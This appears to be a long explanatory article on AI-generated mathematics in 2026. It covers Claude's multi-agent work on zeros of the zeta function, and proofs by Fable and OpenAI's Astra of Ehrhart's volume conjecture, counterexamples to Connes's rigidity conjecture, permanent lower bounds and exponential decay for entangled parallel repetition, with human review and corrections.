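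The argument starts with a large symmetric matrix built from the *N* zeros in a given stretch. Each zero on the critical line contributes at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair also contributes at most one. Calculations with prime numbers show that the eigenvalues add up to about *N* and their squares to about 4*N*/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least *N*² ÷ (4*N*/3) = 3*N*/4 eigenvalues must then be positive. If *p* pairs lie off the line, then *N* − 2*p* zeros lie on it, and there are at most (*N* − 2*p*) + *p* = *N* − *p* positive eigenvalues. So *N* − *p* is at least 3*N*/4, which means that *p* is at most *N*/4 and at least half of the zeros are on the line.

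Half would already have beaten the record by a wide margin. The copy of Claude that coordinated the others wrote that "my prior is that it's wrong", and sent the argument to three reviewers who could not see one another's work. Each was to check for a specific failure: zeros leaking in from outside the stretch, a hidden assumption of the Riemann hypothesis in the prime calculation, or an error in the matrix algebra. None found a fatal flaw. A fourth reviewer repaired the approximations. Another agent, given only the statement of the prime calculation, proved it again in two ways.

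The next morning a new agent replaced Cauchy–Schwarz with a sharper inequality that uses more of the structure of the off-line pairs, and the share rose to two thirds. Two more reviewers re-proved that inequality and searched for counterexamples among 100,000 random examples. After ten passes Claude concluded that checking its own work again would find nothing new, and that the proof needed a human specialist.

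#### What people added

Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then checked and condensed the proof. Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, two experts on the zeta function, commented on the manuscript, and another Anthropic employee, Eric Easley, oversaw a Lean version. People also had to correct the history. The agent that searched the literature had credited a key ingredient to Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, but Aryan had proved an important case first. On 13 August, Anthropic updated its post with a corrected paper.

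Claude had supplied one missing step in a programme that others had nearly finished. Hugh Montgomery obtained the same two thirds in 1973 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and recent papers had removed that assumption from all but the last part of his argument. In September, Lamzouri (2026) gave a conceptually simpler proof in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* and described Claude's as "technically intricate".

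Anthropic published far more about this run than about the other two. Besides the paper and the Lean files, it released a 95-page reconstruction of the two decisive agent runs and a complete annotated transcript of the one that reached one half. The full session log, with internal identifiers removed, is available on request.

### What this suggests about the five problems

The last column of the table contains what Alpöge stated about the August run, except where it is marked as an inference.

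| | Unit distance | Jacobian | Zeta function | Five problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos | Fable | Unreleased research version | Fable |
| Source of the problem | OpenAI's announcement | Mathew | Sumner | OpenAI's list |
| Parallel copies | Yes, number unknown | Unknown | About 60 | Probably (inferred) |
| Prompt | Unknown | Encouraging | Encouraging, quoted in part | "Generic" |
| Internet | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for the literature | No |
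| Internal checking | Unclear | Unclear | 13 reviewers | Probably (inferred) |

The parallel copies are the safest inference, because Alpöge himself pointed to the unit-distance set-up and The Decoder's description of it is specific. An encouraging prompt is also quite likely. "Keep going" and "believe in yourself" would count as generic, since they fit any problem and contain no mathematics. Anthropic's staff had used such prompts in July and would again a day later. Internal reviewers are a weaker guess, because the three-step harness from May doesn't obviously include a reviewing stage. Still, announcing five proofs in unfamiliar fields after a day without having the model check them would have been odd.

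The zeta run also makes the 24 hours more believable. Its first breakthrough took three and a half hours and its second session about a day and a half, and a company with enough computers could run five problems at the same time.

In other respects the Riemann hypothesis run is a poor guide. It had internet access, and Sumner kept sending messages, so it was less independent than a run that Alpöge could call "totally autonomous". Its sixty subagents also failed to prove the hypothesis and produced a different theorem, which counted as a success only because nobody had specified in advance which theorem was needed. On the five problems, Fable had to reach particular results or something close to them.

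Readers also can't tell from three successes how often such runs succeed. Anthropic described the fruitless first session on the Riemann hypothesis because the second one produced something. If both had failed, the public would probably never have heard of either, and Claude may have failed on other problems without any public report. Brown admitted as much about OpenAI's attempts.

People seem to have contributed very little of the mathematics in these runs, but they chose the problems. Buzzard, who was delighted with the Jacobian result, told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions of their own. Mathew asked a good question in July, and OpenAI had chosen the unit-distance conjecture and the five problems. The zeta function theorem is a partial exception, because Sumner picked the Riemann hypothesis but an agent working on something else produced the theorem.

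## The two problems in pure mathematics: Connes's rigidity conjecture and Ehrhart's volume conjecture

Two of Alpöge's five problems, numbers 4 and 8, are in pure mathematics. He reported that Fable and Astra had found basically the same argument for Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which implies that they found different ones for Connes's rigidity conjecture. A paper on Anthropic's file server, probably one of the PDFs he promised, supports him on Connes's conjecture. The difference is understandable, because a proof of Ehrhart's conjecture has to reach an exact number in each dimension, and few methods are that precise, whereas any suitable pair of groups refutes Connes's.

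### What Ehrhart asked

A lattice point is a point whose coordinates are all whole numbers. A convex body is a solid, bounded shape that contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Its centroid is its centre of mass, assuming uniform density. In 1964 Eugène Ehrhart conjectured that if the centroid of a convex body in *n* dimensions is the only lattice point in its interior, then its volume is at most (*n* + 1)ⁿ/*n*!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The boundary may contain other lattice points.

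In the plane the bound is 3²/2 = 9/2, and the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) reaches it:

- Its centroid is the average of its corners, which is (0, 0).
- A point (*x*, *y*) is inside if *x* and *y* are both greater than −1 and *x* + *y* is less than 1. For whole numbers this means that neither is negative and their sum is at most 0, so only the origin qualifies.
- Two sides of length 3 meet at a right angle, so the area is 9/2.

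Without the condition on the centroid, there would be no limit on the volume. For any *L* greater than 1, the triangle with corners (−*L*, 1), (*L*, 1) and (0, −1/*L*) also has the origin as its only interior lattice point, but its centroid is well above the origin and its area is *L* + 1.

If the body is symmetric about the origin, Minkowski's theorem limits the volume to 2ⁿ. In the plane that is 4, the area of the square with corners (±1, ±1). The triangle has a larger area because it is not symmetric, and Ehrhart's conjecture is about how much volume asymmetry can add. In three dimensions, Ehrhart's bound is 32/3, compared with 8 for the cube. In every dimension a simplex, the counterpart of the triangle, reaches the bound.

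### What mathematicians knew before

Ehrhart proved the planar case in 1955, and in 1979 he proved the bound for simplices in every dimension. For general bodies, the best proven bounds were far above the conjectured one. According to the history in OpenAI's manuscript, a symmetrisation argument combined with Minkowski's theorem gives 4ⁿ, and several groups have since lowered this, most recently to 4ⁿ times a factor that shrinks exponentially with *n*. In ten dimensions, 4ⁿ is 1,048,576 and Ehrhart's bound is about 7,148.

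Robert Berman and Bo Berndtsson proved the exact bound for a family of polytopes (bodies with flat faces) in which no face lies beyond the first layer of lattice points parallel to it. Benjamin Nill and Andreas Paffenholz extended this to a wider class and found a small example that their method did not cover, the parallelogram with corners ±(3/2, 1/4) and ±(3/2, 5/4). Its vertical sides, at *x* = ±3/2, lie beyond the first column of lattice points. Ehrhart's planar theorem covers this parallelogram, whose area is only 3, but nobody could prove the bound for similar bodies in higher dimensions.

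### How the new proof works

OpenAI's narration describes a long attempt to reduce the problem to Minkowski's theorem by replacing the body with a symmetric one. The obvious candidate is the overlap between the body and its mirror image through the origin. For the triangle, this is a hexagon of area 3, while Minkowski's theorem allows 4, so the overlap is too small to give the conjectured bound. A subtler replacement has exactly the right volume for the simplex. The conjecture would follow if that replacement were never too small for other bodies, but Astra could not prove this. The simplest arguments of this type give a bound of (*n* + 1)ⁿ, without the conjecture's division by *n*!.

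The successful proof gets the *n*! by counting. In six steps, it turns the question about the body *K*, whose centroid is at the origin, into one about functions of complex variables.

1. **Replace the body with a function.** By an earlier theorem of Berman and Berndtsson, there is a smooth convex function *φ* whose slopes fill exactly the interior of *K*, in such a way that the total of e^(−*φ*) over all of space equals the volume of *K*. For the segment from −1 to 1, for example, the slope of *φ* at *x* is tanh(*x*/2), which runs from −1 to 1.
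2. **Turn lattice points into functions.** Take *n* nonzero complex variables and multiply whole-number powers of them, as in *z*₁²/*z*₂. If e^(−*φ*) serves as a weight, such a product has finite total size exactly when its list of exponents is a lattice point inside *K*. The origin is the only one, so only constants have finite size. With the weight e^(−*kφ*), the exponents may lie anywhere inside a copy of *K* enlarged *k* times, so for large *k* there are about vol(*K*) × *k*ⁿ independent functions.
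3. **Count how strongly these functions can vanish at one point.** A function vanishes to order *j* at a point if all terms of degree below *j* are missing from its Taylor series there. This imposes about *j*ⁿ/*n*! conditions, and here the factorial appears. There are enough functions to satisfy the conditions until *j* reaches about *ck*, where *c* is the *n*th root of *n*! × vol(*K*). The average order of vanishing is at least *ck* × *n*/(*n* + 1).
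4. **Deform *φ*.** Give more and more weight, as a parameter *t* grows from 0, to the functions that vanish most strongly. The total in step 1 then shrinks. Let *L*(*t*) be the logarithm of the factor by which it has shrunk. By step 3, the initial slope of *L* is at least *cn*/(*n* + 1).
5. **Limit the shrinkage.** Very close to the chosen point, the strong vanishing cancels the extra weight, and the deformed function stays bounded. This holds on a ball whose radius is proportional to e^(−*t*/2). Since *n* complex dimensions are 2*n* real ones, the ball's volume is proportional to e^(−*nt*), and the total cannot shrink faster than that. So in the long run the average slope of *L* is at most *n*.
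6. **Compare the slopes.** *L* is convex, so its slope never decreases, and its initial slope cannot exceed *n* either. Therefore *cn*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *n*, which gives *c* ≤ *n* + 1. This is Ehrhart's bound, *n*! × vol(*K*) ≤ (*n* + 1)ⁿ.

For the triangle, *c* = √(2 × 9/2) = 3. The lower and upper limits on the initial slope are then both 2, so the argument is tight in this case.

The hard part is proving the convexity of *L* in step 6. Even if the deformed function is convex in *t* at every point, the logarithm of the total may not behave in the same way. In the narration's counterexample, the function is 0 at one point and 2*t* at another. Both are straight lines and therefore convex, but the combined quantity −log((1 + e^(−2*t*))/2) has a slope that falls from 1 to 0, so it is not convex. Astra also tried an inequality that would have controlled the problem directly, but could not make it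 work.

The proof gets convexity from the condition that there is only one interior lattice point. The Bergman kernel measures, at each point, how large a function of total size 1 can be. Only constants have finite size, even after the deformation, so the kernel reduces to one divided by the total. A theorem Berndtsson published in 2006 then makes *L* convex. The proof uses the lattice-point condition in step 6 and the condition on the centroid in step 1.

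OpenAI acknowledges that most of the ingredients are older than the proof. Kento Fujita used the same count of vanishing orders in 2018 to get a sharp volume bound in algebraic geometry, and Berman and Berndtsson had used a similar convexity argument for their special polytopes. The new insight was that the whole argument works for an arbitrary convex body, without assuming that its corners have rational coordinates or that its faces are close to the origin. The proof is therefore more an expert combination of known methods than a new theory, but it is still impressive because the people who developed those methods had not found it.

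MathWorld's *Ehrhart Volume Conjecture* credits the theorem to OpenAI's AI-generated proof. The equality problem, which it lists as open, is whether every body that reaches the bound is the simplex, up to a change of coordinates that preserves the lattice. The narration sketches a possible approach to this problem but does not claim a proof, and Liu's follow-up paper addresses it.

### Why two models might find the same proof

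Fable's proof of Ehrhart's conjecture does not seem to be public, so the evidence that it shares an argument with OpenAI's proof is Alpöge's comparison, made within about a day of OpenAI's publication. He presumably meant the main line of argument, which uses the function *φ*, counts vanishing orders, and compares slopes. The proofs could still differ in how they establish convexity, the step where a mistake is most likely.

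Either leakage or a shared training set that contained most of the proof in pieces would explain the match. The second explanation is quite plausible. A search for previous work on Ehrhart's conjecture soon turns up Berman and Berndtsson, who had obtained the same bound with Bergman kernels and convexity. Fujita's count supplies the missing factorial. A model that had learned these papers well had a strong hint about which tools to combine.

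The exact constant also limits which arguments can work. Every inequality in a proof of Ehrhart's bound must be an equality for the simplex, since any loss would produce a larger constant. This rules out most general methods for estimating volumes, including those behind the 4ⁿ bounds. Two strong mathematicians working separately might well have found the same argument too.

The match on Ehrhart is only weak evidence of leakage, since the other four arguments apparently differ. Alpöge volunteered the information about the match, which counts slightly in his favour.

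### From a group to an algebra

Connes's conjecture concerns groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a square or the whole numbers with addition. Two groups are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the names of their elements.

Every group *G* has a von Neumann algebra, written *L*(*G*). Its construction starts with a space that has one perpendicular axis for each element of *G*. Each element *g* gives an operator on this space, which moves the axis for *h* to the axis for *gh*. *L*(*G*) consists of all sums of complex multiples of these operators, together with all limits of such sums in a suitable sense. Its elements can be added and multiplied, and the question is whether one can recover *G* from this algebra alone.

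Often this is impossible. For example, there are two different groups with four elements. In one, every element combined with itself gives the identity (the operation that changes nothing). The other is clock arithmetic with four hours, where 0 is the identity and 1 + 1 is 2. Both groups are commutative, meaning that order doesn't matter, and the algebra of any commutative group with four elements is the complex-valued functions on four points, so the two groups have the same algebra. All infinite, countable commutative groups also share a single algebra.

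Less commutative groups can have the same problem. Mathematicians usually consider only ICC groups, in which every element *g* except the identity has infinitely many different conjugates *hgh*⁻¹ as *h* varies over the group. This ensures that the algebra doesn't break up into simpler pieces. In 1976 Alain Connes proved that all amenable ICC groups, of which there are a great many, have the same algebra. A group is amenable, loosely speaking, if one can take a sensible average over it.

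### Why Connes expected rigidity

Property (T), which David Kazhdan introduced in 1967, is close to the opposite of amenability. Suppose a group with property (T) acts by rotations and reflections on a space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions. If, for any finite set of group elements and any distance, however small, there is a vector of length 1 that each element in the set moves by less than that distance, then the whole group leaves some nonzero vector fixed.

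The whole numbers do not have this property. Let the number 1 rotate one plane by an angle of 1 radian, a second plane by 1/2, a third by 1/3, and so on. This hardly moves vectors in the later planes, but it leaves no nonzero vector exactly in place. The group of three-by-three whole-number matrices with determinant 1 does have property (T).

Connes showed in 1980 that property (T) makes a group's von Neumann algebra unusually rigid. He then conjectured that two ICC groups with property (T) are isomorphic if they have the same von Neumann algebra. The idea dates from a 1982 paper, and Connes listed it as an open problem in his 1994 book.

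Later work gave reasons for optimism. Connes and Vaughan Jones proved that the algebra of an ICC group determines whether the group has property (T). Sorin Popa showed that at most countably many ICC groups with property (T) can share an algebra, and asked whether the number must be finite. Other researchers constructed groups that their algebras determine completely, including some with property (T). Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, *W∗-superrigidity for property (T) groups with infinite center* (2025) proved several cases of a related conjecture for groups that are not ICC. It remained open whether property (T) alone is enough for the algebra to determine an ICC group, as Connes expected.

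### OpenAI's counterexamples

OpenAI's narration starts with a failed approach, which was to take different finite groups with the same algebra and build them into a larger group. A finite piece of that kind destroys the ICC condition, and spreading copies of it over infinitely many places destroys property (T). The difficulty was to construct two different groups that have the same algebra and satisfy both conditions.

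The solution begins with groups that combine a commutative group *A* with a group *K* that acts on it. By a standard formula, the algebra of the combined group depends on a space of points attached to *A*, the probabilities of regions in that space, and how *K* moves the points. The points also have an addition rule, which determines *A* but does not affect the algebra. If two addition rules fit the same space, probabilities and movements, they give two groups with the same algebra.

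The smallest example uses four points, each a pair of bits (*x*, *y*), and two ways of adding them:

| Rule | (*x*, *y*) + (*x*′, *y*′) | (1, 0) + (1, 0) | Resulting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a carry | (*x* + *x*′, *y* + *y*′) | (0, 0) | Every element added to itself gives zero |
| With a carry | (*x* + *x*′, *y* + *y*′ + *xx*′) | (0, 1) | Clock arithmetic with four hours |

All sums of bits are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The term *xx*′ is the carry from ordinary binary addition, where 1 + 1 makes 10. Each point has probability 1/4 under either rule.

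OpenAI's construction replaces the two bits with two infinite collections of bits, again with and without carries. The carry only shifts the second collection by an amount that depends on the first, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The acting group *K* consists of four-by-four matrices with determinant 1 whose entries are polynomials in *t* with whole-number coefficients. It includes only those that become the identity matrix when *t* = 0 and multiples of 3 are ignored, so repeating any element of *K* other than the identity a finite number of times never gives the identity. The carries must also be compatible with every matrix in *K*. The proof ensures this by letting the first collection of bits describe linear functions and the second describe quadratic ones.

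The rule without carries gives a group that OpenAI calls Λ, and the rule with carries gives Γ₀. The formula shows that they have the same algebra. But Γ₀ contains an element that returns to the identity after exactly four repetitions, and every element of Λ that returns does so after one or two, so the groups are not isomorphic.

To refute Connes's conjecture, it remains to prove that both groups are ICC and have property (T). It is enough to prove this for Λ, because Γ₀ has the same algebra and therefore also has both properties, by results that include the theorem of Connes and Jones.

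Property (T) for Λ reduces to a counting argument. *K* acts on columns of four polynomials with coefficients modulo 2, and each column gives a test that can distinguish a point of the space from zero. Every nonzero point passes at least a quarter of these tests, because a nonzero quadratic expression in bits is nonzero for at least a quarter of all inputs. But *K* can only exchange columns whose four entries have no common factor, and about one eighth of the columns fail this condition. In the worst case, this leaves 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 of all columns as useful tests, or one seventh of those that *K* can exchange, and that fixed fraction is enough. The matrices are four by four because, with columns of three polynomials, a quarter of the columns would have a common factor and the same lower bound would be zero.

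Two groups would have settled the conjecture, but OpenAI's theorem gives infinitely many. If the carry starts *m* positions later, the probabilities and the movements stay the same, so the resulting group Γₘ has the same algebra as before. The number of certain elements that *K* moves to only finitely many places determines *m*, so no two of the groups are isomorphic. There is 1 such element for Γ₀, 16 for Γ₁ and 256 for Γ₂. As MathWorld notes, this also gives a negative answer to Popa's question of whether the number of groups with the same algebra must be finite. It shows that Popa's own limit of countably many was the best possible.

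OpenAI's proof relies on substantial earlier theorems, especially one by Mikhail Ershov and Andrei Jaikin-Zapirain that establishes property (T) for matrices of polynomials. The proof does not settle an important part of Connes's idea. According to the narration, the classical examples known as higher-rank lattices, such as the three-by-three whole-number matrices, may still be recoverable from their algebras.

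### A second counterexample on Anthropic's server

At least one of Alpöge's promised PDFs seems to have reached Anthropic's file server after all. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* disproves Connes's conjecture using different groups from OpenAI's. Its link to Fable is a fairly strong inference. The paper is on the server where Alpöge had planned to put the proofs, it settles problem 4, and the construction is different, as his remark about Ehrhart implied. But someone at Anthropic could have produced it later or with another model.

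Both of its groups combine ℤ⁴, the lists of four whole numbers under addition, and Sp₄(ℤ), the four-by-four whole-number matrices that preserve a certain antisymmetric way of pairing vectors. In the first group, the matrices only act on the lists. In the second, multiplying two matrices also produces an extra element of ℤ⁴, and no relabelling by elements of ℤ⁴ removes all of these extras. Mathematicians call such a combination non-split. The four-hour clock is a small example, since it consists of two two-element groups joined in this way.

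The algebra allows more ways to relabel. The points attached to ℤ⁴ form a four-dimensional torus (a box whose opposite faces are joined), and each extra element becomes a function on the torus. The paper gives explicit functions that cancel the extra elements, so the two algebras coincide. These functions also use a carry, which occurs when coordinates between 0 and 1 wrap around because their sum passes 1.

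| | OpenAI | Paper on Anthropic's server |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices | Four by four, with polynomial entries | Four by four, with whole-number entries |
| Groups with the same algebra | Infinitely many | Two |
| First difference between the groups | An element that returns after four repetitions | Only one group is split |
| Popa's question | Answered | Still open |

OpenAI's theorem is stronger, because a single pair of groups does not show whether the number must be finite. The pair on Anthropic's server is easier to describe and uses more familiar groups, which some specialists may prefer. If Fable proved the result about this pair, it solved problem 4 as Connes posed it but did not prove everything in Astra's theorem, much as happened with the unit-distance conjecture in May.

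Both constructions depend on the fact that the algebra is unaffected by a carry, and someone who had read OpenAI's proof could have adapted that idea to whole-number matrices. But the formula behind the idea is standard, and if a model had been copying a finished proof, there would have been little reason to change the groups, the carry and the way of telling the groups apart. Zhou, working with Sol and other systems, had also drafted a counterexample before OpenAI published, so Astra's proof was not the only route to one. Alpöge's account of an independent solution is probably right for this problem.

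## The three problems in theoretical computer science: the permanent, repeated quantum games and the closest vector problem

Alpöge's other three problems, numbers 5 to 7, come from theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can do with limited resources. OpenAI's theorem sets a limit in each case.

Fable's proofs of these three results do not seem to be public. Alpöge implied that they differ from OpenAI's. The structure of OpenAI's proofs gives some idea of how much another proof could differ.

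### The permanent and the determinant

The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products you can form by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two entries from the same column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products get a minus sign. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 and the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2.

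The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can turn most of the table into zeros and then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. For a ten-by-ten table this takes a few hundred multiplications, although the definition involves 3,628,800 products. Subtracting rows changes the permanent, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for it. A method from 1963 avoids listing all the products, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of rows.

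If each entry of a matrix is 1 when a certain worker can do a certain job and 0 when they can't, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, according to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

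OpenAI's theorems concern two ways of computing with additions, subtractions and multiplications:

- An arithmetic circuit starts with the entries of the table and any constants. Each of its gates combines two earlier results, and later gates can reuse a result as often as they like. The size of the circuit is the number of gates.
- An arithmetic formula has to compute a result again every time it needs it. Its size is the number of leaves, the places where an entry or a constant appears.

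A circuit for (*a* + *b*)⁴ needs only three gates, because it can add *a* and *b*, square the sum, and square the result. The formula (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*) computes the same polynomial but has eight leaves.

Before August, the best lower bound for circuits that compute the permanent was little more than a count of the inputs. A table with *n* rows has *n*² entries, the permanent depends on all of them, and each gate joins only two results, so a circuit needs at least *n*² − 1 gates. This bound is exact for a two-by-two table, where computing *ad* + *bc* takes three gates. For larger tables, the known circuits are exponentially bigger, but nobody had proved that the number of gates must grow faster than *n*². For formulas, researchers had a lower bound of order *n*³, based on a method that Kalorkoti published in 1985.

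### The new lower bounds

Astra improved both bounds. The last column gives the explicit versions from OpenAI's manuscript, which hold once *n* is large enough.

| | Earlier order | New order | Explicit lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates in a circuit without division | *n*² | *n*² log log *n* | (*n*²/144) × (log₂ log₂ *n* − 3) |
| Leaves in a formula | *n*³ | *n*⁴/log *n* | *n*⁴/(128 log₂ *n*) |

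The bound for formulas holds even if they may divide, with 192 in place of 128.

The improvement for circuits is tiny in practice. The double logarithm grows so slowly that the explicit bound exceeds *n*² − 1 only when log₂ log₂ *n* is above 147, and such an *n* has about 5 × 10⁴³ digits. The theorem is interesting because it was the first proof that the circuit size needed for the permanent grows faster than the number of entries. The bound for formulas is more substantial and passes *n*³ at about 1,330 rows. Both bounds were superseded in late November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that the permanent needs circuits larger than any polynomial in *n*, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. This result also covers formulas, which are a special kind of circuit.

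The proof for circuits works by counting the solutions of equations:

1. **Many solutions require many multiplications.** The equations *x*² = 1 and *y*² = 1 together have four solutions, because *x* and *y* can each be 1 or −1. If a circuit instead raises *k* variables to the power *d* − 1, and one sets all *k* results equal to nonzero constants, there are (*d* − 1)ᵏ solutions. A circuit with *q* multiplications turns this into a system of *q* quadratic equations, which by Bézout's theorem has at most 2^*q* isolated solutions. So *q* must be at least *k* log₂(*d* − 1).
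2. **Derivatives provide the equations.** The permanent is a single polynomial, so it gives only one equation. But Baur and Strassen showed in 1983 how to extend a circuit so that it also computes all the partial derivatives of its output, with at most three times as many multiplications. A polynomial is therefore expensive if its derivatives, set equal to constants, have many solutions.
3. **The permanent has to be broken up first.** All the derivatives of the full permanent vanish whenever two rows are zero, and this happens too often for step 1 to give a useful bound. Astra therefore filled part of the table with constants that split the permanent into separate blocks.
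4. **The blocks are large enough.** Together they contain on the order of *n*² free entries, and their degree *d* is about a quarter of log₂ *n*. Putting these numbers into step 1 gives the order *n*² log log *n*.

A small example illustrates step 3. The table with rows (*u*, *v*, 1, 1), (*w*, *z*, 1, 1), (*p*, *q*, 2, −2) and (*r*, *s*, 2, −2) has permanent −8(*uz* + *vw*) + 2(*ps* + *qr*). No product mixes letters from the top two rows with letters from the bottom two. A mixed product would leave one top row and one bottom row for the last two columns, where their entries are (1, 1) and (2, −2). The permanent of those entries is −2 + 2 = 0, so the mixed products cancel. The general construction uses complex numbers to make the unwanted products cancel in the same way.

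The proof for formulas is quite different. Astra marked about 2 log₂ *n* entries, no two of them in the same row or column, and wrote the permanent as a polynomial in the marked entries. These entries have at least *n*² combinations, each with a coefficient made up of unmarked entries. Astra proved that nearly *n*² of these coefficients are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation connects them.

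In a formula, each leaf with a marked entry accounts for at most four independent coefficients, so the few marked entries must appear about *n*²/4 times in total. The table contains roughly *n*²/(2 log₂ *n*) non-overlapping groups of such entries, and adding up their leaves gives a total of order *n*⁴/log *n*.

Neither argument works for the determinant, where a group of *k* marked entries has at most *k*² + 1 independent coefficients. That is reassuring, because small circuits can compute the determinant, and an argument that also showed it needs large ones would have to be wrong. Hrubeš and Joglekar had already used the same grouping of entries in 2025 for a different model of computation, as OpenAI acknowledges.

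Problem 5 thus consists of two theorems with unrelated proofs. Alpöge's post gives only the problem's number, so Fable may have proved the bound for circuits, the bound for formulas, or both. For circuits, any bound growing faster than *n*² would have been new. For formulas, OpenAI explains that its method cannot give a bound above the order *n*⁴/log *n*, so a different argument might have led to a different bound, possibly a better one.

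### Games for two entangled players

In a two-player game, a referee chooses a pair of questions at random and sends one to Alice and the other to Bob. They can agree on a plan beforehand, but can't communicate once the questions arrive. Each sends back an answer, and a rule known in advance decides whether they both win or both lose.

Entangled players also share a pair of quantum systems prepared before the game. Each player measures one system and uses the result to choose an answer. This can correlate their answers more strongly than any plan could, but it does not let them send messages.

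The standard example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Each player receives a random bit as a question and answers with a bit. The answers must differ if both questions are 1 and match otherwise. Two players who always answer 0 win with probability 3/4. No strategy without entanglement does better, because to win in all three cases where the answers must match, both players must give the same fixed answer to every question, so they lose when both questions are 1.

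With entanglement, the players' best chance of winning is about 0.854. They share two particles that give equal results with a probability equal to the square of the cosine of the angle between their measurements. Alice measures at 0° for question 0 and at 45° for question 1, while Bob measures at 22.5° and −22.5°. Their measurements are 22.5° apart in the three cases where the answers should agree, so the answers agree with probability of about 0.854. When both questions are 1, the measurements are 67.5° apart, and the answers differ with the same probability.

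In parallel repetition, the referee sends each player the questions for *n* rounds at once, and the players must win every round. For CHSH with entangled players, the chances of winning each round multiply, so the chance of winning all of ten rounds is 0.854 to the power 10, or about 0.21.

In other games, the chance of winning every round can be higher than the product of the chances for each round, because each player sees all of their questions before answering any. This doesn't improve their chance in any one round, but the players can arrange to lose several rounds together, so they win all the rounds more often.

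In one simple game, each player gets a random bit, and the two have to name the same player and correctly state that player's bit. Without entanglement they win at most half the time, and with entanglement at most two thirds. They can win two rounds half the time, although multiplying the single-round limits would give at most 1/4 without entanglement and 4/9 with it. To do this, they name Alice in the first round and Bob in the second, and each assumes that Alice's first bit equals Bob's second bit. Both guesses are right if the two bits are equal and wrong if they differ.

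### From polynomial to exponential decay

Theorists care about repeated games because many proof systems are games in which a verifier questions two provers, who may be lying, and checks whether their answers fit together. If liars can pass a single test with probability 0.9, the verifier would like to run many tests at once to reduce that chance to almost zero. In the 1990s Ran Raz proved that this works for provers without entanglement. If they can't win a game with certainty, their chance of winning *n* copies at once shrinks exponentially with *n*.

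Whether the same holds for entangled players had been open since at least 2004. Researchers proved it for several special classes of games, including those like CHSH, where the only thing that matters about the answers is whether they match. Others got exponential decay by changing the game, for instance by adding dummy questions, but this doesn't settle what happens in the original game.

In 2016 Henry Yuen proved the best result that holds for all games. The chance of winning all *n* rounds is at most a constant, which depends on the game, times log *n* divided by the fourth root of *n*. This bound tends to zero slowly, because doubling the fourth root of *n* takes 16 times as many rounds. A bound that decayed exponentially would halve each time a fixed number of rounds was added.

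OpenAI's theorem establishes exponential decay for every game with finitely many questions and answers. If the best chance in one round is 1 − *ε*, and there are *A* possible answers for Alice and *B* for Bob, the chance of winning all *n* rounds is at most

exp(−*c* *ε*¹³ *n* / (*ε* + log(*AB*))),

where *c* is a positive constant that is the same for all games. The exponent 13 comes from a lossy step in the proof and is probably far from optimal. From the formula for *c* in OpenAI's narration, one can calculate that *c* is below 10⁻⁸. For a game with the numbers of CHSH, the guaranteed bound then takes about 10¹⁹ rounds or more to halve. The actual chance in CHSH halves after four or five. So the theorem settles whether the decay is exponential, but says almost nothing about how many rounds a verifier would need in practice.

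The proof is by contradiction. It turns any strategy that wins all *n* rounds too often into a strategy for one round that beats the best possible chance of winning. The first step is to find a small set of rounds such that players who have won them will very probably win a randomly chosen one of the others. Such a set must exist, because otherwise every further round would cut the players' overall chance of winning by too much. Players who face just one round can then treat it as one of the others and act as if they had already won the chosen set.

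To act as if they had won, Alice and Bob need the quantum state that would remain after those wins. This is hard because the state depends on both players' questions, and each player knows only one. Alice can work out one approximation to the state and Bob another. If both approximations are good enough, known sampling techniques let them prepare the state together without communicating.

The obvious estimate of the error contains a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of winning the chosen rounds, so it is useless when *p* is exponentially small. Astra found an estimate that depends on *p* only through log(1/*p*). If *p* is one in a million, 1/*p* is 1,000,000 but log(1/*p*) is about 14.

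This improvement comes from a different way to describe a measurement. Physicists represent an outcome by an operator *F* and usually apply its square root to get the state after the measurement. If *F* has eigenvalues close to zero, a small change in *F* can change its square root a lot. Astra replaced the square root with the family of operators *F*/(*F* + *u*), one for every positive number *u*. When *F* is a positive number *σ*, the integral of (*σ*/(*σ* + *u*))² over all *u* is *σ*, so the new description gives the same probabilities.

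But it is much less sensitive to changes in *F*, and a quantity related to entropy limits how far it can move. If one reveals the questions round by round, the total movement stays bounded, and a typical round contributes only a small share.

### What Yuen thought of the proof

Yuen (2026) published his reaction, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, on 2 August, the same day as Alpöge's posts. He recalls that he spent a couple of years on the subject as a graduate student and that it led to some of his proudest work. He had always meant to return to the exponential version. About a month before OpenAI's announcement, he gave the problem to GPT-5.5, an older public model, which "didn't make very much progress".

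He presumed that the proof was correct, partly because of the Lean version, but had not yet checked or understood it. He was pleased that it starts where his own paper stopped. He thought the new techniques were probably familiar to specialists in operator theory, at least collectively, but he didn't see why anyone would have tried them. He wanted to know whether some broader theory makes the approach natural and what else it could prove. OpenAI's narration did not help much. He called it "interesting but opaque" because it jumps to the right operators without explaining where they came from. He then spent about an hour putting his questions to ChatGPT and found the answers frustrating.

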